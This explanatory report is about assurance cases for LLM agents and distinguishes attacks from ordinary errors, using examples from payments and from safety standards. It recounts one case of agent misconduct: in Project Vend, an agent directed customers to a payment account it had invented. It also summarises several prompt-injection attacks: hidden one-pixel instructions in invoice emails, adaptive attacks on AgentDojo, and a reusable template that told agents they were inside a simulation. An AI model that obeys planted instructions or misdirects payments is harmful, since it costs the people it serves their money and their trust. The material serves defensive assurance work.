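# Separating attacks from ordinary errors in the assurance of LLM agents

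## What are the two kinds of failure, and what is an assurance case?

An LLM agent is a large language model running in a software loop that lets it call tools and act on other systems. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", also called a harness, that gives the model its tools. An agent can do harm because it made a mistake or because somebody manipulated it. Before giving an agent serious work, an organisation has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In fields such as aviation, engineers support such decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case for an agent has to deal with mistakes and manipulation,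 and it is not obvious that one argument can cover both.

A manufacturing company might use an LLM agent for purchasing. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order and pays by bank transfer. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving an AI access to email, procurement and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. Suppose the agent sends $40,000 to an account that does not belong to the supplier. This could have happened in at least four ways.

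### One wrong payment, four histories

The agent may have misread an 8 as a 6 on the scanned invoice, with no check digit in the account number to expose the error. Current agents make this kind of error. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records, each with one exact figure as its answer. Misread digits caused 36% of the 1,269 failed attempts, and more than a quarter of the wrong numbers were off by a single digit. On one task, 16 of 30 attempts returned the same wrong total because of one faint 8. The tasks favour hard-to-read figures, so a company with clean invoices should expect fewer misreadings. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

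Clean text does not fully remove the problem. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that training rewards a model for a low average error per token (a short chunk of text), which does not guarantee that a long string will be perfect. If a model copies each digit correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it copies *N* digits correctly with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At *p* = 0.9999, about one in 500 copies of a 20-digit account number contains an error.

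Alternatively, the order was ambiguous. The purchasing manager wrote "pay them at the usual account", but the supplier had two accounts on file, and the agent picked the one belonging to a subsidiary that the supplier had since sold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a household example in which a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and it cancels a doctor's appointment.

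A third possibility is a stray instruction. The supplier forwarded a long email thread in which its clerk had genuinely asked a different customer to pay into a temporary account, and the agent acted on that request. A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model architecture that marks the two differently, points out that a conventional model has to infer from context whether to carry out a piece of text or merely process it. The model can get this wrong even when nobody is attacking it.

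Finally, a fraudster may have planted the instruction. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, carried invoices for around $88,000 and looked to a human reader like ordinary invoice fraud. They also contained an instruction for email-reading agents, in white one-pixel type and encoded in special characters. A fraudster need not give a command, since changing the account number on a copied invoice may be enough. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats planted commands as the most typical case of a wider class of attacks, in which a model mistakes attacker-controlled data for something else.

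### Sorting failures by cause

A failure is adversarially induced if it would not have occurred without someone choosing or altering an input in order to produce it. All other failures belong to the agent's baseline unreliability, the failures it shows in ordinary use when nobody is trying to cause them. The planted instruction is therefore a case of adversarially induced failure, while the slip, the ambiguous order and the stray instruction are all baseline unreliability.

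The division is older than LLM agents. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separated intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The second class is narrower than baseline unreliability, since a miscopied account number is not formally correct. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, similarly limits "unintended behavior" to unsafe, goal-directed action that arises from benign inputs "without adversarial manipulation". It excludes plain inability, which also matters to a company that has lost $40,000.

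The two kinds of failure differ in cause, but the mechanism inside the agent can be the same. A fraudster who has studied the purchasing agent might send a deliberately vague email, knowing how the agent will interpret it. The agent then makes the same mistake it made with the manager's vague order, but this failure is adversarially induced. Conversely, if the agent miscopies a digit from an honest invoice while a fraudulent email sits unopened in the inbox, the failure is baseline even though an attacker was present. The definition requires a purpose but not malice, so a failure is also adversarially induced when a colleague tricks the agent for fun. Misbehaviour that originates in the agent itself, such as a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, is baseline because nobody chose an input to produce it, although "error" does not describe it well.

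The outcome does not show which kind of failure occurred, since the bank statement has the same line in all four histories. Often the email doesn't show it either, because "please use our new account from April" reads the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. *PISanitizer* (2025) provides some evidence of this by testing a filter that strips instructions out of the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing attacks on agents, the filter lowered the agent's task score from 0.82 to 0.71 even when there was no attack. In 11 of the 13 cases where the filter made a difference, the material contained harmless instructions that the agent needed for its task. The fact needed to distinguish such instructions from an attack, such as whether an account was legitimate, was usually outside the text.

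The same ambiguity arose on a small scale in a real shop. *Project Vend* describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending business in its San Francisco office. For a time the agent told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. A customer might well have suspected fraud, but no one had tricked the agent. It also sold some goods below cost because it had quoted prices without research, and gave others away because staff had talked it into discounts. Both would appear in the accounts as losses. To Vima recounts that when Wall Street Journal reporters later took over a version of the shop, one of them showed the agent forged board papers suspending all for-profit sales, and everything became free.

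Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the experiment's second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the agent became much better at good-faith business, but staff who set out to fool it still could. This evidence comes from one shop, with no controlled comparison, but it is at least a reason to record ordinary errors and attacks separately.

### Other ways of drawing the line

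Not everyone separates attacks from ordinary errors. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend. They explicitly include accidental failures because motive is often ambiguous. A criminal, a curious user and a security tester may all type the same words.

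This definition lets a developer block a bad output or log an incident without first guessing at anyone's intent, which suits a paper about arranging filters in layers and meeting the incident-reporting duties of the EU's AI Act. But it also counts the purchasing manager who wrote "the usual account" as an attacker. A rate of "successful attacks" would then combine vague orders with fraudulent emails, and testers could raise or lower it by changing the proportions. Judging intent is also less of a problem in testing than in live use, because testers know which inputs they planted.

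Ghosh and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, treat security as part of safety. They define safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as protection against adversarial compromise. A planted instruction is then a security failure, and the transfer that follows is a safety harm. These definitions let them trace a weakness in one component to the person who loses money, even when safety and security belong to different departments. But a few pages later, after showing that both kinds of problem hurt users, they say they will use the two terms interchangeably. If a vendor calls an agent "safe" in this sense, a buyer still does not know whether anyone tested it against an attacker.

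NIST nests the terms the other way, using security as the broad term and including under it the risk that an uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. In its announcement, NIST says that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from the engineering of critical systems such as flight control, use neither scheme in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. In their classical usage, safety is about harm that a system does to its environment, and security is about harm that the environment does to the system. This distinction is based on the direction of harm rather than intent, and a payment to a fraudster falls under both.

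People use "safety" and "security" to mean such different things that neither word reliably distinguishes errors from attacks. The causal question can distinguish them, but answering it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and what somebody intended, and a company investigating a lost payment may know neither.

### How security researchers describe an attack

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that gets a language model to do what the attacker wants. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the ordinary interface. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will come across it while working for someone else, such as a web page or a supplier's email. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection by the source of the text, which has no legitimate authority to direct the system. A supplier, for example,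 can write what it likes in its email but has no authority to decide whom the agent pays. The weakness exists because many applications mix instructions and outside data in one context without a reliable boundary, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains. Definitions differ on whether prompt injection requires an attacker. Those in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, and in *LLM01*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, both involve an adversary. *Agentic AI Security*, by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), also recognises a "non-intentional" kind, which would include a stray instruction that nobody planted as an attack. From here on, this report uses "prompt injection" only for cases that involve an attacker.

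A threat model describes an attacker's access, knowledge, goal and budget. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives one for indirect injection with four fields: the attacker is outside the system, cannot see its inner workings, aims to corrupt what it does, and may act once or persistently. It leaves out budget, though it matters a good deal whether a fraudster can send one email or ten thousand. For the purchasing agent, a threat model might describe an outsider who can email the company, does not know the agent's instructions, wants a transfer to a particular account, and can make 50 attempts.

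The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. If testers plant a fraudulent email in 200 runs and the agent pays the thief in 30, the ASR is 15%. The figure depends on what counts as success. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example an experiment in which some attacks succeeded if the model swore and others if it revealed its hidden instructions. Studies also use different denominators, so their rates may not be comparable even for the same agent.

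### Claim, argument, evidence

An ASR or an error rate is a test result, and an assurance case is more than a pile of test results. It has to explain why the results support a conclusion about the system in use. The usual parts are a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. A fragment for the purchasing agent might run:

The claim is that, in ordinary use, the agent sends fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 to a wrong account. The evidence is a test on 10,000 invoices, in which the agent sent 3 payments to a wrong account. The argument is that the test invoices match the company's real ones in kind and frequency, so the error rate in the test predicts the error rate in use.

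Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim (3 wrong payments in 10,000) from the useful claim drawn from it (fewer than 1 in 1,000 in use). The argument connects the two, and they expect the case to cite a theory that justifies the step. In this fragment the theory is statistical sampling. If the test invoices are a fair, independent sample of the real ones, 3 errors in 10,000 put the true rate below about 8 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the useful claim holds.

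It holds at least for the agent the company tested. Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and a fairly stable body of evidence, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI-driven systems undermine both assumptions. A new model version in the harness could suddenly make the evidence from the 10,000 invoices out of date.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the case to record defeaters, which are claims that challenge some part of the argument and that the developers must either refute or accept as a remaining risk. One defeater for the fragment is that the test scans were sharper than the scans suppliers really send. The company can answer it by testing on worse scans. Another is that nobody tried to defraud the agent during the test, which the company could not answer by testing on 10,000 more honest invoices.

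## Why does an ordinary error rate say little about an attacker?

The test on 10,000 honest invoices is good evidence about honest invoices because of how the testers picked them. Reliability engineers spell this out with a simple model. Each input *x* that the agent might meet has a frequency *P*(*x*) in ordinary use, and the agent has some probability θ(*x*) of failing on it. The chance *Q* of a failure on the next input is the sum of these products over all inputs:

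*Q* = Σ *P*(*x*) θ(*x*)

The frequencies together form the operational profile, the mix of inputs the company expects in real use. Suppose 1% of invoices are blurred, and the agent gets 1 in 20 of the blurred ones wrong but only 1 in 10,000 of the clean ones. Then *Q* is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 6 in 10,000. At a company where 10% of invoices are blurred, the same agent would fail about 51 times in 10,000. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) concludes that we can strictly speak of a system's reliability only in a stated environment.

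### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes at all in *n* test payments. Its true failure probability *p* need not be zero, since it may simply have been lucky. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

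Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) states for independent trials in which the event never occurs. The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

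The purchasing agent made 3,000 payments without a failure, which puts its failure rate at no more than about 1 in 1,000. If the company makes 100,000 payments a year, that rate would still allow up to about 100 wrong ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) raises the same concern about models that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release to answer billions.

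Still, the bound holds under assumptions that honest suppliers more or less satisfy. The test payments have to be a random sample from the operational profile, one result must not influence the next, and both the agent and the profile have to stay as they were during the test.

An attacker breaks these assumptions. The fraudster decides what arrives, so the frequencies in the test no longer apply. Each attempt can build on what the last one revealed, so the attempts are not independent. A fraudster whose email works once will send it again, which shifts the profile towards whatever the agent handles worst. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list all possible attacks in advance, even in principle, because attackers sometimes invent new ones. They conclude that security never offers the fixed operational profile on which reliability figures depend. They concede that natural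 events also produce inputs that an owner could have anticipated but didn't. They would still use a probability model, but they think the difference between attacks and natural events calls for care with its details.

### The attacker looks for the worst input

*Q* is an average over emails, weighted by how often each one occurs. A particular wording might make the agent pay a stranger nine times out of ten but appear in only one honest email in a billion. It would add less than one in a billion to *Q*, and a test on 3,000 honest emails would have about a 3 in a million chance of including it. A fraudster who knew the wording could use it deliberately and would still be paid nine times out of ten.

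The fraudster cares about the largest value of θ(*x*) among the inputs they can reach. An agent can have a lower *Q* than its competitor but a higher maximum, so ranking agents by error rate may place the less secure one first.

Jones and colleagues define "aggregate risk" as the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once, and "worst-query risk" as the highest failure probability among those queries. They found that worst-query risk grows predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are useful, but the simulated attackers drew all their queries from one fixed distribution and did not adapt. An attacker who studies each failure and changes approach is no longer drawing queries from a distribution the testers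 have measured.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, made an early measurement of how much such a search can gain. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. CAISI tried indirect injections on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of runs.

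CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on the rest. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company's set-up. Only the attacks differed between the two measurements, so the model's rate of ordinary errors cannot have changed.

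### Trying again

An attacker who finds no good input can still repeat a bad one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

An attack that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, a 95% chance in 3,000, and a 99.995% chance in 10,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and at that rate an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. A company may accept losing one payment in 1,000 to misread digits, but it would be less willing to accept that rate if a fraudster could collect $40,000 by sending a few thousand cheap emails.

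Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the same formula and warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. They also tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small older model. None of the requests succeeded on a single try, but with 100 answers to each, half produced at least one answer that a second model judged harmful. A cruder check, which only looked for words of refusal, put the figure at 100%, but it also counted incoherent or off-topic answers, and had more chances to make that mistake with 100 answers per request.

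The simple formula fails in CAISI's other experiment, where CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times. The attacks' goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

That increase is large, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If each of 25 independent attempts had a 57% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would be 0.43<sup>25</sup>, or less than one in a billion, so the success rate should have been almost 100%. The runs were separate, so the probability of success probably differed between tasks. For example, if four of the five attacks worked 71% of the time and the fifth never worked, the average success rate for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth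 would not, giving a success rate of 80%. The actual figures were probably less neat, but CAISI reports that some tasks were well above the average and others well below it.

The remedy is to apply the formula to each task and average afterwards. With *m* tasks, and a success probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for task *i*:

ASR after *k* attempts = (1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>]

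This can never exceed the result of putting the average probability into the simple formula. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use it to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments on repeated attempts. For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over many tasks shrinks much more slowly, because a small group of very hard tasks still has no successful attempt long after the rest do. If the share of tasks without a success falls inversely with the square root of the number of attempts, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve it. Llama 3 8B did not follow this slow pattern in the data they examined. It had no such group of hard cases, and every harmful prompt eventually worked on it.

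Testers can also make the opposite error and underestimate the risk. If they try each attack 100 times and enter the measured success rates into the formula, an attack that failed every time is predicted never to succeed, however often it is repeated. By the rule of three, its true success rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in attacks on chat models. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 12 percentage points on average, and those that missed were too low. In one case the prediction was 77% and the true figure was 93%. Fitting a smooth distribution to the success probabilities, so that a run of failures counts as a low rate rather than zero, cut the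 average error to 1.7 points.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks by success rate can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters in the prompt did worse than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A tester who measured only the single-attempt attack success rate would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat.

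These calculations assume that the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. Attackers who revise their text do better, at least against some models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents that read web pages, first with fixed planted instructions and then with up to 64 attempts revised in response to the agent's behaviour. Against Kimi K2, success rose from 0.6% of tasks to 95%. Sixty-four independent repeats at 0.6% would have reached about 32% at most, so the revisions must have produced inputs that were more likely to succeed.

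### Why a second copy helps less

Engineers often compensate for unreliable parts by using more of them. The company might run three copies of its purchasing agent on every invoice and pay only the account that at least two of them choose. If each copy errs on 1 in 1,000 invoices, at random and independently of the others, at least two will err on the same invoice about 3 times in a million. This would greatly reduce errors and require only some extra computing.

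Whether the company gets it depends on what the copies have in common. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the relevant equation for two systems A and B that process the same input:

*P*(both fail) = Σ *P*(*x*) θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The last term, the covariance, is large when both systems find the same inputs difficult. Two copies of one model have the same θ, so their covariance is the variance of θ and can't be negative. If every invoice carries the same 1-in-1,000 risk, the variance is zero and both copies fail together once in a million. But if the agent always misreads one smudged invoice in 1,000 and never errs on the others, both copies fail together once in 1,000, which is as often as one copy fails alone.

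Ordinary errors often lie towards the bad end of this range, even when the models are different. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in the study got 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those problems. That was more than twice as many shared failures as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

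Redundancy therefore has limits even without an attacker. But in ordinary use, the company receives inputs that fool most copies only as often as they happen to occur, while an attacker can send only those inputs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which a single sample fails more than half the time (cases at exactly half count for half). That share may be tiny in honest mail, but if a fraudster has a text that fools one copy 80% of the time, every message the fraudster sends can be such a case. A majority vote among three copies then helps the fraudster, raising the text's success rate from 80% to about 90%.

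Littlewood and Strigini caution against concluding from this that redundancy is useless in security in general. They give the example of the 13 root servers at the top of the Internet's naming system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server has 13 times the work, but one who finds a back door in software that all the servers share has hardly any extra work. Three copies of a language model that read the same email are much closer to the second case.

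Using different models should make the fraudster's task harder, because the text then has to work on all of them, but how much harder is uncertain. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who practises on the stronger model may therefore have a good chance against the weaker one with no extra work. The competition may exaggerate this a little, since participants could adapt a method that had worked on one model to the next.

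Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer of defence to be strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. For payments, that favours a second check of a different kind. An ordinary program that compares the account number with the supplier file does not interpret the email, so the email's wording cannot affect the comparison, and a fraudster would have to tamper with the file.

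### Measuring effort instead of time

Reliability engineers usually state failures per hour of operation or per task. Littlewood and colleagues argued in 1993 that neither suits deliberate attacks, because a system may run for years without a breach simply because nobody has attacked it. They proposed to replace time with the effort that the attacker spends. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

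*R*(*e*) = *P*(*E* > *e*)

which gives the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort *e*. Effort in their sense covers money, hours, skill and practice on a similar system elsewhere. It even covers a bribe, which takes no time to speak of but is more likely to work the larger it is. For the purchasing agent, a simple version might count emails. The company could then claim that an outsider who sends 50 fraudulent emails has less than a 1% chance of obtaining a payment, which is a statement about *R*(50) that testers can try to refute.

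To predict how many frauds to expect in a year, the company also needs to estimate how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately keep this estimate separate from the agent's resistance to attack. Attackers' effort depends on the world outside the system and is much harder to find out than resistance, which is a property of the system itself. Some security standards now rate the effort an attack requires, though in broad classes rather than as a curve.

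How *R*(*e*) falls as effort grows was an open question in 1993. Attackers will probably try their best ideas first, which makes success less likely with each further unit of effort, but they also learn, which makes it more likely. Littlewood and colleagues thought that these two tendencies might cancel out, and that an owner who faces many small attackers might see breaches arrive at a roughly constant rate. They also considered that *R* might never reach zero, so some systems would survive unlimited effort. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes later experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward, in which some of the same researchers took part.

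LLM agents are easier to study because an attempt takes little effort and testers can count it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which resembles the constant rate of 1993. The match is imperfect because the competition counted every success, including later uses of a trick that had already worked, while *E* refers to the first breach through a given weakness. For several models, successes also rose faster for a stretch, perhaps because somebody had found a good method and others reused it. For attacks on chat models, Feng and colleagues measured how many attempts per request an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. Three combinations of attack and model required 223, 320 and 484 attempts, and estimates from the first 200 attempts came within about 20% of these figures.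 This is close to the kind of measure that Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, with the number of attempts standing in for effort.

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues against using probability here at all. On this view, once somebody has a working exploit, the chance of harm depends on whether a capable person chooses to use it. That choice may follow from something like a quarrel with a lover, which no engineering concept covers. Ladkin would instead rate how far an attack has progressed: whether anyone knows of the weakness, whether a way to exploit it exists, whether there is a route into the system, and whether the exploit is already inside.

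Littlewood and Strigini reply to such objections that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that the owner is still uncertain when the next one will occur. They recall that engineers once raised much the same objection to probabilities for software faults. They also admit that one-off attacks by hostile governments leave almost nothing to extrapolate from. Ladkin's objection is persuasive against a claim such as "there is a 2% chance of a successful fraud this year". It has less force against *R*(*e*), which covers only what happens if somebody attacks, not whether anybody will.

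A more practical difficulty is that attackers can reuse earlier work. Ladkin points out that people can buy, sell or give away an exploit once it exists, and Littlewood and colleagues expected breaches to come in clusters, since the first use of a weakness can make the next ones easy. In the competition, one template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on 9 models. All 63 successful attacks in that group came from a single participant. Finding the template may have taken that person days, but anyone who has a copy can try it on a new agent in a minute. Anyone reporting a figure for *R*(50) therefore has to specify whether the attacker starts with no earlier attacks to copy or with everything that other attackers have already published.

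## How do engineering standards rate accidental and malicious causes?

Process plants, cars and aircraft can also cause harm by accident or because someone attacks them. In all three industries, the published standards that engineers follow use one scale for accidental causes and another for malicious causes.

| Industry | Accidental causes | Malicious causes |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | IEC 61508: maximum failure rates for hardware, prescribed working methods against design errors | IEC 62443: the kind of attacker that each part of the plant must withstand |
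| Cars | ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for harm without a malfunction | ISO/SAE 21434: the time, skill and access that an attack takes |
| Aircraft | Certification rules: a maximum rate per flight hour for each severity of failure | AMC 20-42 and ED-202A: no weakness that an attacker could exploit to unacceptable effect |

### Process plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. Several industries have adapted it. Developers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much risk it has to remove. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the failure limits. If the valve has to close less than once a year on average, it must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 occasions at SIL 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. For functions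 in constant use, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* notes that these figures relate to random hardware failures. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia attributes such failures to wear and tear that occurs at random times, and contrasts them with systematic faults, such as errors in a system's specification or design. A plant can count how often one type of valve sticks and use the count to predict how likely the next valve is to stick. A programming error, however, is in every copy of the program from the first day, and developers normally remove it once they find it.

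IEC 61508 therefore addresses systematic faults by prescribing how developers must work. Lundteigen lists measures such as documenting each step and dividing the system into small modules, which developers must apply more thoroughly at higher SILs. For new software, the standard favours programming languages that allow extensive automatic checking and discourages features that are hard to verify, such as pointers. Aviation takes a similar approach. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a warning in DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error "in the same way as for random hardware failures".

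Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508:2010 requires developers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they judge an attack reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threat and then, under clause 7.5.2.2, look for vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* objects that the standard "does not require any specific actions to enhance or ensure cybersecurity". The same chapter explains how an attack can invalidate a safety analysis. Engineers may assume from experience that a reactor overheats no more than once a year, but an intruder could overheat it every day and could also block the sensor that is supposed to trigger the shutdown.

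The third edition will change little about this. National committees finished voting on its first part on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. According to IEC (2026), the scope statement keeps malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis but otherwise provides no "normative requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk". An earlier draft, which BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* reproduces, called protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of a system's life once an assessment had found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. That sentence is missing from IEC's summary of the final text. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 mailing-list message by a committee insider, warned that the draft of the time left cybersecurity "essentially completely" out.

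IEC 61508 refers its users to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control systems, for security requirements. Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a plant into zones and the connections between them, and set a target security level for each. Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026) outlines this procedure. Level 2 means protection against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Levels 3 and 4 assume attackers with sophisticated means and specialised skills, with moderate resources and motivation at level 3 and extensive resources and high motivation at level 4. Security levels and SILs both run up to 4, but neither can be converted into the other, because a SIL limits how often a function may fail and a security level describes an attacker.

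Level 1 covers casual or coincidental violations, which need not be attacks. Similarly, the security risk assessment in IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, has to consider "unintended events resulting from human error" as well as intentional attacks. The purchasing agent's stray instruction would fit here, since the agent obeys a clerk who has no authority over it and never meant to instruct it. Classified by cause, this failure is part of the agent's baseline unreliability, but a security team working to IEC 62443 could reasonably count it as a violation to prevent.

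### Cars

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, any of three standards could apply, depending on the cause. *Differences and Synergies Between Functional Safety, SOTIF, and Cybersecurity* summarises their scopes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers harm from "functional insufficiencies", as when every part worked as designed but the camera could not pick out a dark coat at dusk. ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone tampered with the camera's signal.

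ISO 26262 has its own integrity levels, A to D. Engineers assign them based on how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. The standard takes the car's specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes as an example. If nobody specified that an automated car should slow for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, and ISO 26262 will not lead anyone to fix it.

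For attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 combines the severity of the damage with how feasible the attack is. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists three permitted ways of rating feasibility: by the attacker's route into the system, by part of a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or by "attack potential". In the attack-potential method, which is the most detailed, assessors award points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, explains the factors, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives the standard's example values for most of them.

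| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding a weakness, then developing and applying an exploit | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | The skill the attacker needs | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | How closely guarded the necessary information is | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
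| Window of opportunity | The access the attacker needs | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | The necessary hardware and software tools | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke tools 9 |

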